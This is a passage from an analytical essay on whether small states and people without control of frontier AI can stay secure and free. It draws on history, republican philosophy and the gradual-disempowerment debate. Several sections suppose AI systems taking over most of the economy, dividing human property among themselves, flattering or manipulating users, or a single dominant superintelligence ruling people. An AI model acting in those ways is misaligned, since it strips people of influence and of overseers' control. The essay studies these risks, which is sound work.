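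The Emirates also aren't typical. Few countries can offer hundreds of billions of dollars and cheap energy, which are valuable because the United States is currently short of both. Iceland was a valued partner in 1951 but later lost its bargaining power, and the Emirates could too. Their bargaining power would last longest if the race between the United States and China stayed close, since each would want to keep partners away from the other.

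The other options also have weaknesses. Countries that specialize can let foreign companies buy the asset that made them important, as Britain did with the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Hedging requires a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, doubts that most countries can realistically control their own AI, especially if training the best models keeps requiring enormous amounts of money and energy.

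### What Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland are doing

None of the three is trying to build frontier AI. Luxembourg mostly pools resources with the rest of the EU. It already had a national supercomputer, MeluXina, and at the end of 2024 the EU chose the country to host one of its first "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers designed for AI. In 2025 Luxembourg's government signed a partnership with Mistral, the French AI developer. Mistral's models are less capable than the American ones, but the US government can't order them switched off.

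Singapore hedges between American and Chinese AI, as it does in trade. A government-backed programme, AI Singapore, adapts open-weight models to South-East Asian languages, which the big developers tend to neglect. It built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta, and in late 2025 it released one built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's companies and ministries also use American models.

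Iceland relies mainly on American companies for AI. Its most urgent worry is that Icelanders may drift towards English if AI works badly in Icelandic. In 2023 the government and a local language-technology company helped OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and in 2025 the education ministry began a trial of Claude with teachers. Iceland also has cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power and a cold climate, which suit data centres. Leicht thinks countries should trade assets of this kind for access. Chatham House suggests that a few Nordic countries could invest in green data centres together, and Iceland would be an obvious candidate.

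## People without control of capable AI

Iceland's government could get excellent terms for American AI and Icelanders could still do badly if their own government and the companies running the AI had no reason to treat them well. Americans have the same problem even though their country leads in AI, since an ordinary American has no more control over a frontier model than an Icelander does. So the argument from small states has to work for people as well as for countries, and people have different protections than countries do.

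### What a person has instead of land and an army

A state has territory, recognition from other states and seats in international organisations. It may have an army, and it can look for new patrons if its old one leaves, as Iceland did after 2006. A person has a vote, legal rights, property and perhaps the chance to move abroad, but she relies on others to enforce all of these.

A vote matters because officials count it and because soldiers and police obey the winner. Rights matter because judges uphold them and other officials carry out the judgments. Courts and land registries make a house somebody's property, and an owner of foreign shares relies on courts in another country. To emigrate, a person needs one government to let her leave and another to let her in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to leave any country, but a right to enter only their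 own.

A small state can lose one protection and keep the others. Iceland lost its American base but kept its NATO membership, its ties to its Nordic neighbours and its access to the EU's market. A person's protections are more likely to fail together, because they all depend partly on her own government. A government that stops holding honest elections can also replace the judges, freeze bank accounts and cancel passports.

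Two layers protect a citizen of Luxembourg. The inner layer is her own state, with its elections, courts and police. The outer layer is the treaties, courts and friendly states around Luxembourg, which keep invaders out and restrain Luxembourg's government. She can take her own state to the European Court of Human Rights, and she can move to any other EU country.

If a foreign government gets far ahead in AI, it can ignore the outer layer. Her own state would still be on her side but couldn't do much for her. If her own government uses AI to rule without its people's cooperation, she loses the inner layer, but she might still appeal to Strasbourg or leave for Belgium, provided Belgium's government hasn't done the same. If AI systems hold power across many countries, she loses both layers at once, because the governments that make up the outer one have lost control too.

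Citizens of the leading country already have less outside protection against their own government than citizens of small states do. No foreign court can give an American a binding judgment against the US government, and no other state is strong enough to enforce one. An American is still safer from foreign powers than a Luxembourger is.

### When governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets both on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and simply by being needed. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on the towns they come from. American workers have earned about 60 per cent of the country's output for over a century, so most of what companies sell has to appeal to people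 who work for a living.

People could stop being needed without anyone plotting against them. Companies would replace workers to match their competitors' costs, and governments would automate their offices and armies to keep up with rival governments. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer needed its people would lose less by ignoring them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that countries became democracies largely because educated citizens with political rights made better armies and richer economies.

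Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies look after people who bring them money or could threaten their hold on power. Governments that live off oil don't need productive citizens, and many of them neglect schools and hospitals, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments that live off AI to behave the same way, and they suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies began to pay a share like that, governments would have much less financial reason to care about workers.

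But oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but from 263 to only 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south.

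*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, misses this variation when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. People whose government doesn't need their work can be well off if it has another reason to spend money on them.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would remain a reason for rulers to provide for their people. A ruler who buys off his people can change his mind later. AI surveillance would help him find organisers before they had organised anything, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. This corresponds to a fall in C, the cost of conquest, in the case of states.

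Drago and Laine put more hope in Norway, which had been a working democracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per Norwegian. They cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for the rich democracies, but by their figures oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway's government still depends mainly on people's work for its revenue, so we can't learn from it what a democracy does when it stops needing workers.

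Retired people may be a better test. They mostly don't work, can't strike, and receive more from governments than they pay in tax. Yet pensions are among the largest items in nearly every rich democracy's budget, and votes must be part of the reason. This supports the law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026), which replies to Kulveit and his co-authors that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and can use that power to redistribute the gains, perhaps to those who lose their jobs to automation.

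But pensioners have allies whom the government does need. Their children work, and other workers expect to grow old. If nobody worked, pensioners would have no such allies to insist on the payments. Elections also depend on soldiers and police to uphold the results. Today a president who ignored an election would need thousands of people to go along. If the soldiers and police were machines, he might need only the few people who could give them orders.

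Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would replace lost wages. But a government that relies on income tax needs its people to work, and a basic income would make people rely on the government instead. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think that solving the economic problem through the state makes the political problem worse.

The token-tax proposal in *Position* is partly an answer to this. It calls for governments to soon start taxing tokens, the chunks of text that AI models read and write, before governments lose the incentive to tend to citizens' needs. Once a government had the tax, it would have every reason to keep it but less reason to keep spending the proceeds on its citizens, so it is the spending that needs legal protection.

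### Aristocrats and ordinary people

Someone can accept all of this and still think that people will live well. Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI and the economy for Epoch AI, argued for this view in January 2025, in the discussion of Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He said that the aristocracy lost its power during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, because the economy was growing for everybody. He thinks AI systems that pursue their own aims could likewise take over most of the economy while people get richer.

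Barnett bases his optimism on property and law rather than jobs, since he has described ways in which AI could push wages below what a person needs to live on. Retired people live on savings, pensions and investments, and he thinks everyone could do the same. He adds that the rest of the world could already easily rob or kill any one of us if it decided to, but we don't live in fear of this because the law protects us.

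This is the small-state argument applied to individuals. Like Luxembourg, a person is hopelessly outmatched and safe anyway.

Ian Turner replied in the same discussion by asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The challenge is fair, although chimpanzees had no laws for humans to inherit, and AI systems would start out in an economy full of human laws. A stronger objection is that law protects individuals today partly because no one is far stronger than the rest. Your neighbours want robbery punished because they could be the next victims. Powerful AI systems might want rules against robbing each other without caring whether those rules protected people.

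AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most people already have little power. If you left your job, someone similar would replace you. Your shopping does not move prices, and your vote almost never decides an election. Scientists you will never meet develop the technology that changes your life, and recommendation software you don't understand selects much of what you watch. Still, most people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. Millidge doubts they would mind much if AI systems replaced the distant bankers, officials and engineers who decide so much for them.

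He is right that an individual's influence is tiny, but it adds up across many people. A company can survive losing any one worker, but it has to pay enough to keep most of them. Voters regularly remove governments, though no single voter can. The median person benefits from this combined power without exercising much of it herself, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose it.

The aristocrats' comfort has the same weakness when used as evidence. British aristocrats lost power to other Britons, in a country that needed healthy workers and reliable courts and built institutions that served everybody. They also lost it gradually, to people who respected property, which doesn't always happen. In Russia, the Bolsheviks took the aristocrats' land.

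### Too small a share to be worth taking

Millidge's more original argument is that human property could become safer as it becomes less important. If the AI economy grows until people own a tiny fraction of everything, AI systems would gain little by joining together to take that fraction, and they would have to break property rules that they use among themselves. Millidge thinks that a billionth of the reachable stars would be enough for trillions of people to live in abundance. By his figures, rich societies spend around 30 per cent of output on welfare and 0.1 per cent on foreign aid, both much more than a billionth, so a modest amount of goodwill towards people among AI systems might be enough.

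In the calculation of whether to seize a weaker state, this means V is small compared with everything else the AI systems care about, and R, the losses that others would impose on the attacker, is still substantial. Rivalry among kings protected the small German states in much the same way.

Millidge makes an exception for a single dominant AI. With no rivals to object and no need for property rules, it would leave people nothing unless its makers had made it care about them. He also accepts that very fierce competition among AI systems could eliminate whatever they left for people, although he thinks very intelligent systems would be good at avoiding such competition.

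The German states also show how his argument could fail when there are several powers. In 1803 the stronger states agreed to divide the small ones among themselves and continued to respect each other's land fairly well. AI systems might likewise divide people's property among themselves while respecting each other's. As with small states, a small V helps only if the costs of taking the property don't shrink too.

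The most serious difficulty is with land and energy. Suppose, for illustration, that people and AI systems each own half of all wealth, and that people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 10 per cent. After 50 years people are about eleven times richer, but their share of wealth has fallen from half to 9 per cent. If machines can make enough of everything, people are much better off, as Barnett predicts. But total wealth has grown about 64-fold, and if the price of land has risen with it, people can buy less than a fifth as much land as before.

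Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence on the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get basic necessities although the economy is booming. People could have unlimited entertainment and still find food and housing hard to afford, because farms and homes would compete with data centres for land and power.

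### Would the people at the top lose control too?

The land example assumed that AI systems earn higher returns on their wealth than people do. Tom Davidson sees no reason to assume this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough, he argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the companies, chips and land, and they can have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them could drive those wages down to the cost of running a chip, and governments could tax anything above that.

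Davidson expects a few people to become extremely powerful while most others lose influence. He doubts that everybody would lose it. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI tells them the truth, they will see that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a way to stop it. He thinks some scenarios in which all humans lose power make sense even if developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. But he guesses they are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

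Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power is different from real power. Britain's tax office still bears the king's name. Its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, and at first the king decided what they charged and how the money was spent, but he no longer does. Someone could likewise own an AI company on paper but have very little say over what it did. Kulveit also expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, not the people in office. Politicians would then approve decisions they hadn't made. If the AI did obey the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

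Another commenter objected that kings didn't just drift into irrelevance. Parliament executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. On this reading, the British monarchy is an example of a violent takeover followed by prudent concessions. The example supports Barnett's view as well as Kulveit's, because the king lives very comfortably.

Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about property. Kulveit said that people who lived off investments would depend more on the state, because it would have to keep enforcing their property rights. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A third participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that somebody who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. The participant added that most people in the United States and Canada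 had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so owning "the economy" through ordinary funds could mean missing the part that grew fastest. Others pointed out that the same legal barrier would exclude most AI systems too, which makes it a reason to expect a few rich investors to pull ahead of everyone else.

To make people less dependent on yearly decisions, Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. The income would then continue without new legislation. A government could still confiscate the investments, but taking them from millions of owners is harder to disguise than letting a payment fall behind prices.

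He also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, competing for customers who preferred AI that flattered them. Companies would gradually stop selling AI that told people unwelcome truths. Owners who wanted to keep up would have to use AI that kept nearly all the gains for its own purposes, and they would adopt beliefs that made this seem acceptable. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely.

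A little evidence supports the step about flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' view of reality or leading them to judgments and actions that weren't really their own. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, so a company that trained its AI only on customer satisfaction might make the problem worse. The paper connects this to Kulveit's scenario by suggesting that people who rely on AI in this way could outcompete those who don't. That remains a conjecture, since the study didn't measure who got ahead.

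Most people will care less than Davidson and Kulveit do about whether the few at the top keep control. Even if they lose it, a pensioner in Luxembourg still depends on someone she cannot remove, so what matters to her is the character of whoever has control.

### Human and machine patrons

People who control AI need the same air, water and mild temperatures as everyone else, so they have a reason to keep the planet habitable that AI systems lack. They have parents and children, and most of them want other people's respect. They grow old and die, so even a very bad ruler's subjects eventually get another chance. They also know from experience what hunger and fear are like.

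The shared need for air and food is a weak protection, because rulers who organised famines and deportations had it too, as Stalin did when he deported Estonians. It prevents a ruler from making the world unlivable for everybody, but not from making it terrible for a particular group.

AI systems might be better patrons than people in some respects. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could be less selfish, less narrow-minded and more competent than human leaders, and that refusing to hand it decisions could be a grave mistake. It would also have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. But we have long experience of human rulers and know roughly how they fail. With an AI ruler, we would be relying on its developers having got its aims right. If they hadn't, it might not share any needs with us that would limit the damage. For example, it could slowly take over farmland for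 data centres without hating anybody.

The most likely dangers for people who are less powerful than other people are poverty, exclusion and persecution. If humans are less powerful than AI systems, the range of possible outcomes is wider, from better government than anyone has had to extinction.

### Which protections carry over

Rivalry among strong states helps protect small ones, and this carries over fairly well to people without control of capable AI. Singapore is safer with several great powers than it would be with one, and people would likewise be safer with several AI companies, governments or AI systems that needed rules among themselves. Having little worth taking also helps, as it did for Luxembourg after 1867.

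But a small state mainly needs others to leave it alone, and then its people can earn their own living. A person whose work has no value needs somebody to keep paying her, unless she owns enough to live on. The poorer half of the world's people own about 2 per cent of its wealth. Even if AI systems wouldn't bother to rob people, as Millidge argues, those who own almost nothing would still need someone to support them.

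The analogy works poorly for leverage. Iceland's government could threaten to close the base at Keflavík because it controlled the decision and NATO needed the site. Workers can threaten to strike only if they organise and their employers still need them.

Borders also give states a clear line that individuals lack. When Iraqi tanks entered Kuwait, other governments knew what had happened and could demand that Iraq withdraw. There is no comparable moment when a government stops listening to its people, so foreign governments that wanted to help wouldn't know when to object.

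Changing patrons is much harder for a person than for a state. Icelanders could move to Norway after 2008 because it let them in and had jobs for them. Drago and Laine expect countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need workers, and point out that voters would hesitate to pay a basic income to foreigners. Where you were born could then matter even more than it does now. Threatening to leave would also give people less leverage. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it needed the workers who were leaving, but a government that didn't need workers might welcome their departure.

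Citizens who want lasting protection therefore have a reason to get it into law early, as Davidson advises middle powers to do with their treaties. Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, when the government still got most of its revenue from working people.

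## Whether living well under another's power is enough

Suppose the protections hold, so that a country without frontier AI keeps its borders, its people live long and comfortable lives, and the leading power never mistreats them. The argument's fourth premise is that these people lack nothing that matters. Philosophers have debated a similar claim for decades, mostly about individuals.

### Having enough

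The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the premise its best support in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), although he was writing about money. He argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some people had more. In one example, ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, but eight can survive if they get five units each.

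Frankfurt thought a person has enough money when he can reasonably be content with what he has, even if a little more would be nice. This is more than he needs to barely survive. Frankfurt also thought that comparing yourself with richer people distracts you from working out what your own life requires.

The same reasoning applies to power. The United States has far more power over Luxembourg than Luxembourg has over it, but Luxembourg can still run its schools, pass its own laws and look after its sick. Anyone who thinks Luxembourgers are missing something because of this imbalance has to explain what it is.

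People need enough security, as they need enough food, but unlike the food they need, the defences they need depend on how strong their neighbours are. A garrison that could inflict heavy losses on one attacker may barely hinder another with better weapons. So someone who cares only about having enough still has to watch relative power, because a country can end up with too little security when others grow stronger, even if it has lost nothing itself.

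Frankfurt accepted that inequality can do this kind of indirect damage. In *On Inequality* (2015), which reprints the essay with slight revisions (Weithman 2016), he also concedes that very rich people can gain improper influence over elections and regulators, and he wants laws to prevent it. Small states have no legislature above them to pass such laws.

Contentment can also be a poor guide to what is enough. Leicht imagines an eighteenth-century society that shut itself off from the Industrial Revolution and settled for better sailing ships and nicer houses. Its people might have felt satisfied until they heard about penicillin. If frontier AI led to cures that dependent countries couldn't get, their citizens could fall below "enough" without becoming poorer. But their problem would be a lack of medicine, which a generous hegemon could solve by selling it to them without giving them any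 power.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, thinks even a generous hegemon is a problem. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit finds it absurd to call this slave free, because the slave does everything with his master's permission, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit therefore rejects the view that freedom is only the absence of interference and defines it as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it.

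Somebody can also interfere with you without dominating you. Pettit gives the example of a person who hands a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set and can change. Pettit sees taxes that citizens control through their government as similar. Similarly, Luxembourg obeys EU law that it helped to make, under a treaty it can leave.

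The idea is much older than Pettit, who draws on Roman and English writers. One of them, Joseph Priestley, discussed the American colonists in the 1760s, when they were among the most prosperous and lightly taxed people in the British Empire. Priestley pointed out that a Parliament able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. Many colonists later fought a war partly over this, which is some evidence that prosperous people can still object to how they are ruled. They also had other grievances, including limits on settling land further west.

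In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) Pettit extends the idea to relations between states. He assumes that separate states will continue to exist, and wants those that represent their people to be free from domination by one another. A strong state can dominate a weak one without doing anything to it. If the strong state is watching and could step in, the weak one will avoid whatever might provoke it. As Pettit wrote in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, an international agency or a multinational corporation can also dominate a people. A country whose hospitals relied on a single American AI model would have to worry about both Washington and the company that ran the model.

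Pettit limits the claim to states that represent their people, so a dictator can't invoke it to keep foreigners from criticising him. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this restriction. One reason to reject it is that people under a bad government usually lose something when a foreign power takes control, including the chance to replace that government themselves.

### What would protect a small state from domination

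A worker who can easily find another job has little to fear from a bad-tempered employer. Frank Lovett, who developed Pettit's idea in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), therefore argues that the severity of domination depends partly on how hard it is to leave the relationship. An AI supplier can't make demands that would hurt a country more than switching to another supplier would, because the country would leave. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises middle powers to pool the capabilities that need scale and keep control of how they use AI, so that dependence "does not lead to subordination". Countries can't change their location, though, and Iceland would still be in the middle of the North Atlantic if it left NATO.

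Allies make interference harder, but any ally strong enough to hold off a hegemon can also make demands of the state it protects. Pettit would like weak states to combine, partly because no member could easily dominate the rest. They would still have to agree among themselves, and the hegemon could offer each of them favorable terms for leaving.

Enforceable rules come closest to what Pettit wants, because a small state can win a dispute without anybody's goodwill, as Iceland did in the Icesave case. But this works only if the stronger state accepts the judgment. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and never paid compensation.

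A vote gives a small state some share in making the rules, though a vote that can't change the result, like Luxembourg's in the early European Community, is worth little. A veto is a better defence, but it can also give a small state power that nobody else can check. For years, Luxembourg's veto helped foreigners hide savings from their own tax offices.

Luxembourg has all these protections to some degree against France and Germany. It has far less protection against the United States, because the United States is outside the EU and many of Luxembourg's allies need American protection themselves.

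### The offer to Melos

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to the small Aegean island of Melos. The Melians, who were descended from Spartan colonists, had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, presents the negotiations as a dialogue, which he must have largely composed himself, since he was in exile at the time.

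The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. They thought it mattered only between parties of equal power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They wanted Melos to become an ally and pay tribute, and in return its people would keep their land and avoid a siege.

The Melians offered to be friendly and neutral. The Athenians replied that their subjects would see accepting the offer as a sign of weakness, particularly because Melos was a weak island and Athens ruled the sea. So being small and harmless did not protect Melos. Most of V, the value to Athens of seizing the island, came from the example it could make of Melos rather than from the island's income.

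The Melians also warned that other neutrals would turn against Athens, and that Athens might one day need mercy itself. They trusted Sparta to rescue them, but no help came. During the winter, after some treachery inside the city, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed all the men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 settlers there.

A follower of Frankfurt would have told the Melians to accept Athens's offer if they could trust it. They would have kept their homes and families, and the tribute would probably have been bearable. Athens had assessed Melos at 15 talents in 425 BC, roughly a year's pay for the crew of one warship, though it never collected the money. But nothing stopped Athens from asking for more, and it had sharply raised its allies' tribute that same year. Melos would have been fairly safe as long as it obeyed, but when the city of Scione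 rebelled, the Athenians killed its men and enslaved its women and children.

On Pettit's view, Athens was offering to be the Melians' master, perhaps a kind one. But someone who objects to domination need not refuse such an offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independence was worth 10 to the Melians, paying tribute 7, and destruction 0. Refusing made sense only if they had a better than 70 per cent chance of keeping their independence. If Athenian domination was bad enough in itself to lower the value of paying tribute from 7 to 4, they still needed a better than 40 per cent chance. With a one in ten chance, they should have refused only if they thought paying tribute was almost as bad as destruction.

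Melos was also under Athenian domination before the fleet arrived, since Athens could have attacked in any year and had already done so in 426 BC. At best, refusing the offer would have kept Melos independent until Athens tried again. Pettit's view is more useful for judging the Athenians than for advising the Melians. If a mugger demands your money or your life, you should hand over the money, but he has still wronged you.

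It's not clear that the Melians agreed with their leaders either. The Athenian envoys were heard only by the magistrates and a few leading men, and complained that they were being kept from the people. Those men were certainly risking other people's lives, and under Pettit's restriction they may have had no right to claim freedom from domination on the people's behalf.

The Melians' warning came true eleven years later. The historian Xenophon reports that when Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, the Athenians feared they would suffer what they had done to Melos. Sparta spared them on condition that they gave up their empire and followed Spartan policy, terms similar to those Melos had rejected. The government Sparta backed in Athens killed about 1,500 people. But the Athenians overthrew it in 403 BC and were at war with Sparta again by 395 BC.

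Submission was bad for Athens but temporary, because Sparta's lead did not last. Leicht worries that the leader's advantage in AI could be permanent, in which case giving in would not buy time for a recovery.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Pettit's critics object that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, then almost everyone dominates somebody, and the complaint loses its force. France, for example, would dominate Luxembourg simply because it could quickly conquer it. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) makes a version of this objection. It argues that any group strong enough to restrain a would-be master could also combine against the person it is protecting, so that person can escape one power only by relying on another.

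Pettit answers that one party dominates another only if it has a power to interfere that others don't check, and that domination comes in degrees. A French president who ordered an invasion of Luxembourg would face his own courts and voters, the EU and NATO. An American president who imposes a tariff on Singapore faces much weaker checks. On Pettit's view, then, some weak countries are more dominated than others, and Luxembourg has little to complain about with France.

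Replying to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018), Lovett and Pettit argue that people who might combine are not yet an agent with power over anyone. Your neighbours could all attack you, but they have no plan, no leader and no reason to trust one another. This answer is good for neighbours but weaker for states, because there are only a few great powers, each already has an army and a foreign ministry, and they can strike a deal as quickly as Germany and the Soviet Union did over the Baltic states.

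Pettit's definition also requires someone who dominates. If people lost their influence gradually, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, they might have no master but would be just as powerless.

### A separate harm, or a forecast

Domination is alarming partly because masters change. If a kind hegemon has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it will do so at least once in 50 years is about 64 per cent. Priestley's remark about the last penny was a forecast of this sort. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend the simpler view of freedom as the absence of interference, think such probabilities explain what is bad about the kind master. If he would never interfere, whatever the slave did, they would say the slave was free in practice.

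Pettit replied in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He started from Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner can't become free by ceasing to want to leave, and added that the prisoner can't become free by charming the guard into leaving the door open either. If freedom depended only on the probability of interference, people could become free by flattering the powerful.

Flattery can do harm even when it works. Suppose two small states each face a 1 per cent yearly chance of coercion. One relies on courts and a veto, which sometimes fail, while the other relies on a president's good mood. The second state's diplomats have to praise him, and its newspapers may think twice about what they print. Its people bear these burdens even in years when no coercion occurs. But a careful forecaster could count them as ordinary losses of freedom, so they don't prove that domination is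 a further harm.

The remaining difference is that the second state has no standing to complain, because nobody breaks a rule when the president's mood changes, whereas somebody does when a court fails the first state. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggests that our unease about the kind master is an objection to being somebody's inferior. That seems right for slaves and for citizens whose government needn't answer to them. It is less convincing for small states, because an ordinary Luxembourger can go years without meeting an American who treats her as an inferior. So domination seems a real but modest harm to a small state that is otherwise secure, and a much more serious one inside a country.

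Leicht's worry is mostly a forecast. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he doubts that European countries would still be sovereign "in a relevant sense" once they couldn't refuse American demands. In the introduction, Reed (2026) warns of a slow decline in which such countries wait to be "annexed or discarded".

Whether a country without leverage would be sovereign depends on the kind of sovereignty. Krasner distinguishes legal recognition by other states, freedom from outside authority, and a government's control over its own territory. Such a country could keep its recognition, its UN seat and its police while foreigners decided much of its policy. Iceland was in roughly this position when British troops landed in 1940, and few people would say it had stopped being a state.

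Leicht doesn't treat dependence as intolerable in itself. His plan for middle powers involves what he calls "geopolitical submission" in return for a stake in the new economy. Like the Athenians at Melos, he thinks weak countries should take the best terms available while they are still on offer, but he also expects those countries to gain some bargaining power by doing so, which the Athenians did not.

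If a superintelligence reliably refused to attack weaker countries, as Davidson proposes, the risk of attack could be close to zero, which would satisfy somebody worried only about insecurity. Pettit presumably would not be satisfied unless those countries had some control over the superintelligence, because they would be living at its discretion. But if the realistic alternative were a hegemon with a 64 per cent chance of turning on them within 50 years, most people would probably choose the superintelligence, provided they could be sure that it worked.

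In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti imagines a more extreme case of a kind master, in which a well-meaning superintelligence takes over and people become "something like pets". He also thinks democracies might keep respecting voters they no longer needed, though he calls that "a fragile arrangement". He argues that even if people found new work as fitness instructors, craft brewers or podcasters, their strikes would achieve nothing.

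A well-kept dog has enough, but it doesn't care who makes the rules. Frankfurt measured "enough" by the life a person has reason to want. If people care about governing themselves, a comfortable life with no say in how they are governed could fall short by his standard as well as by Pettit's. Millidge doubts that most people would mind such a life. The Icelanders who voted in August 2026 against reopening talks with the EU seem to have cared about governing themselves, though it is hard to know how many voted over sovereignty and how many over economic concerns such as the price of cod.
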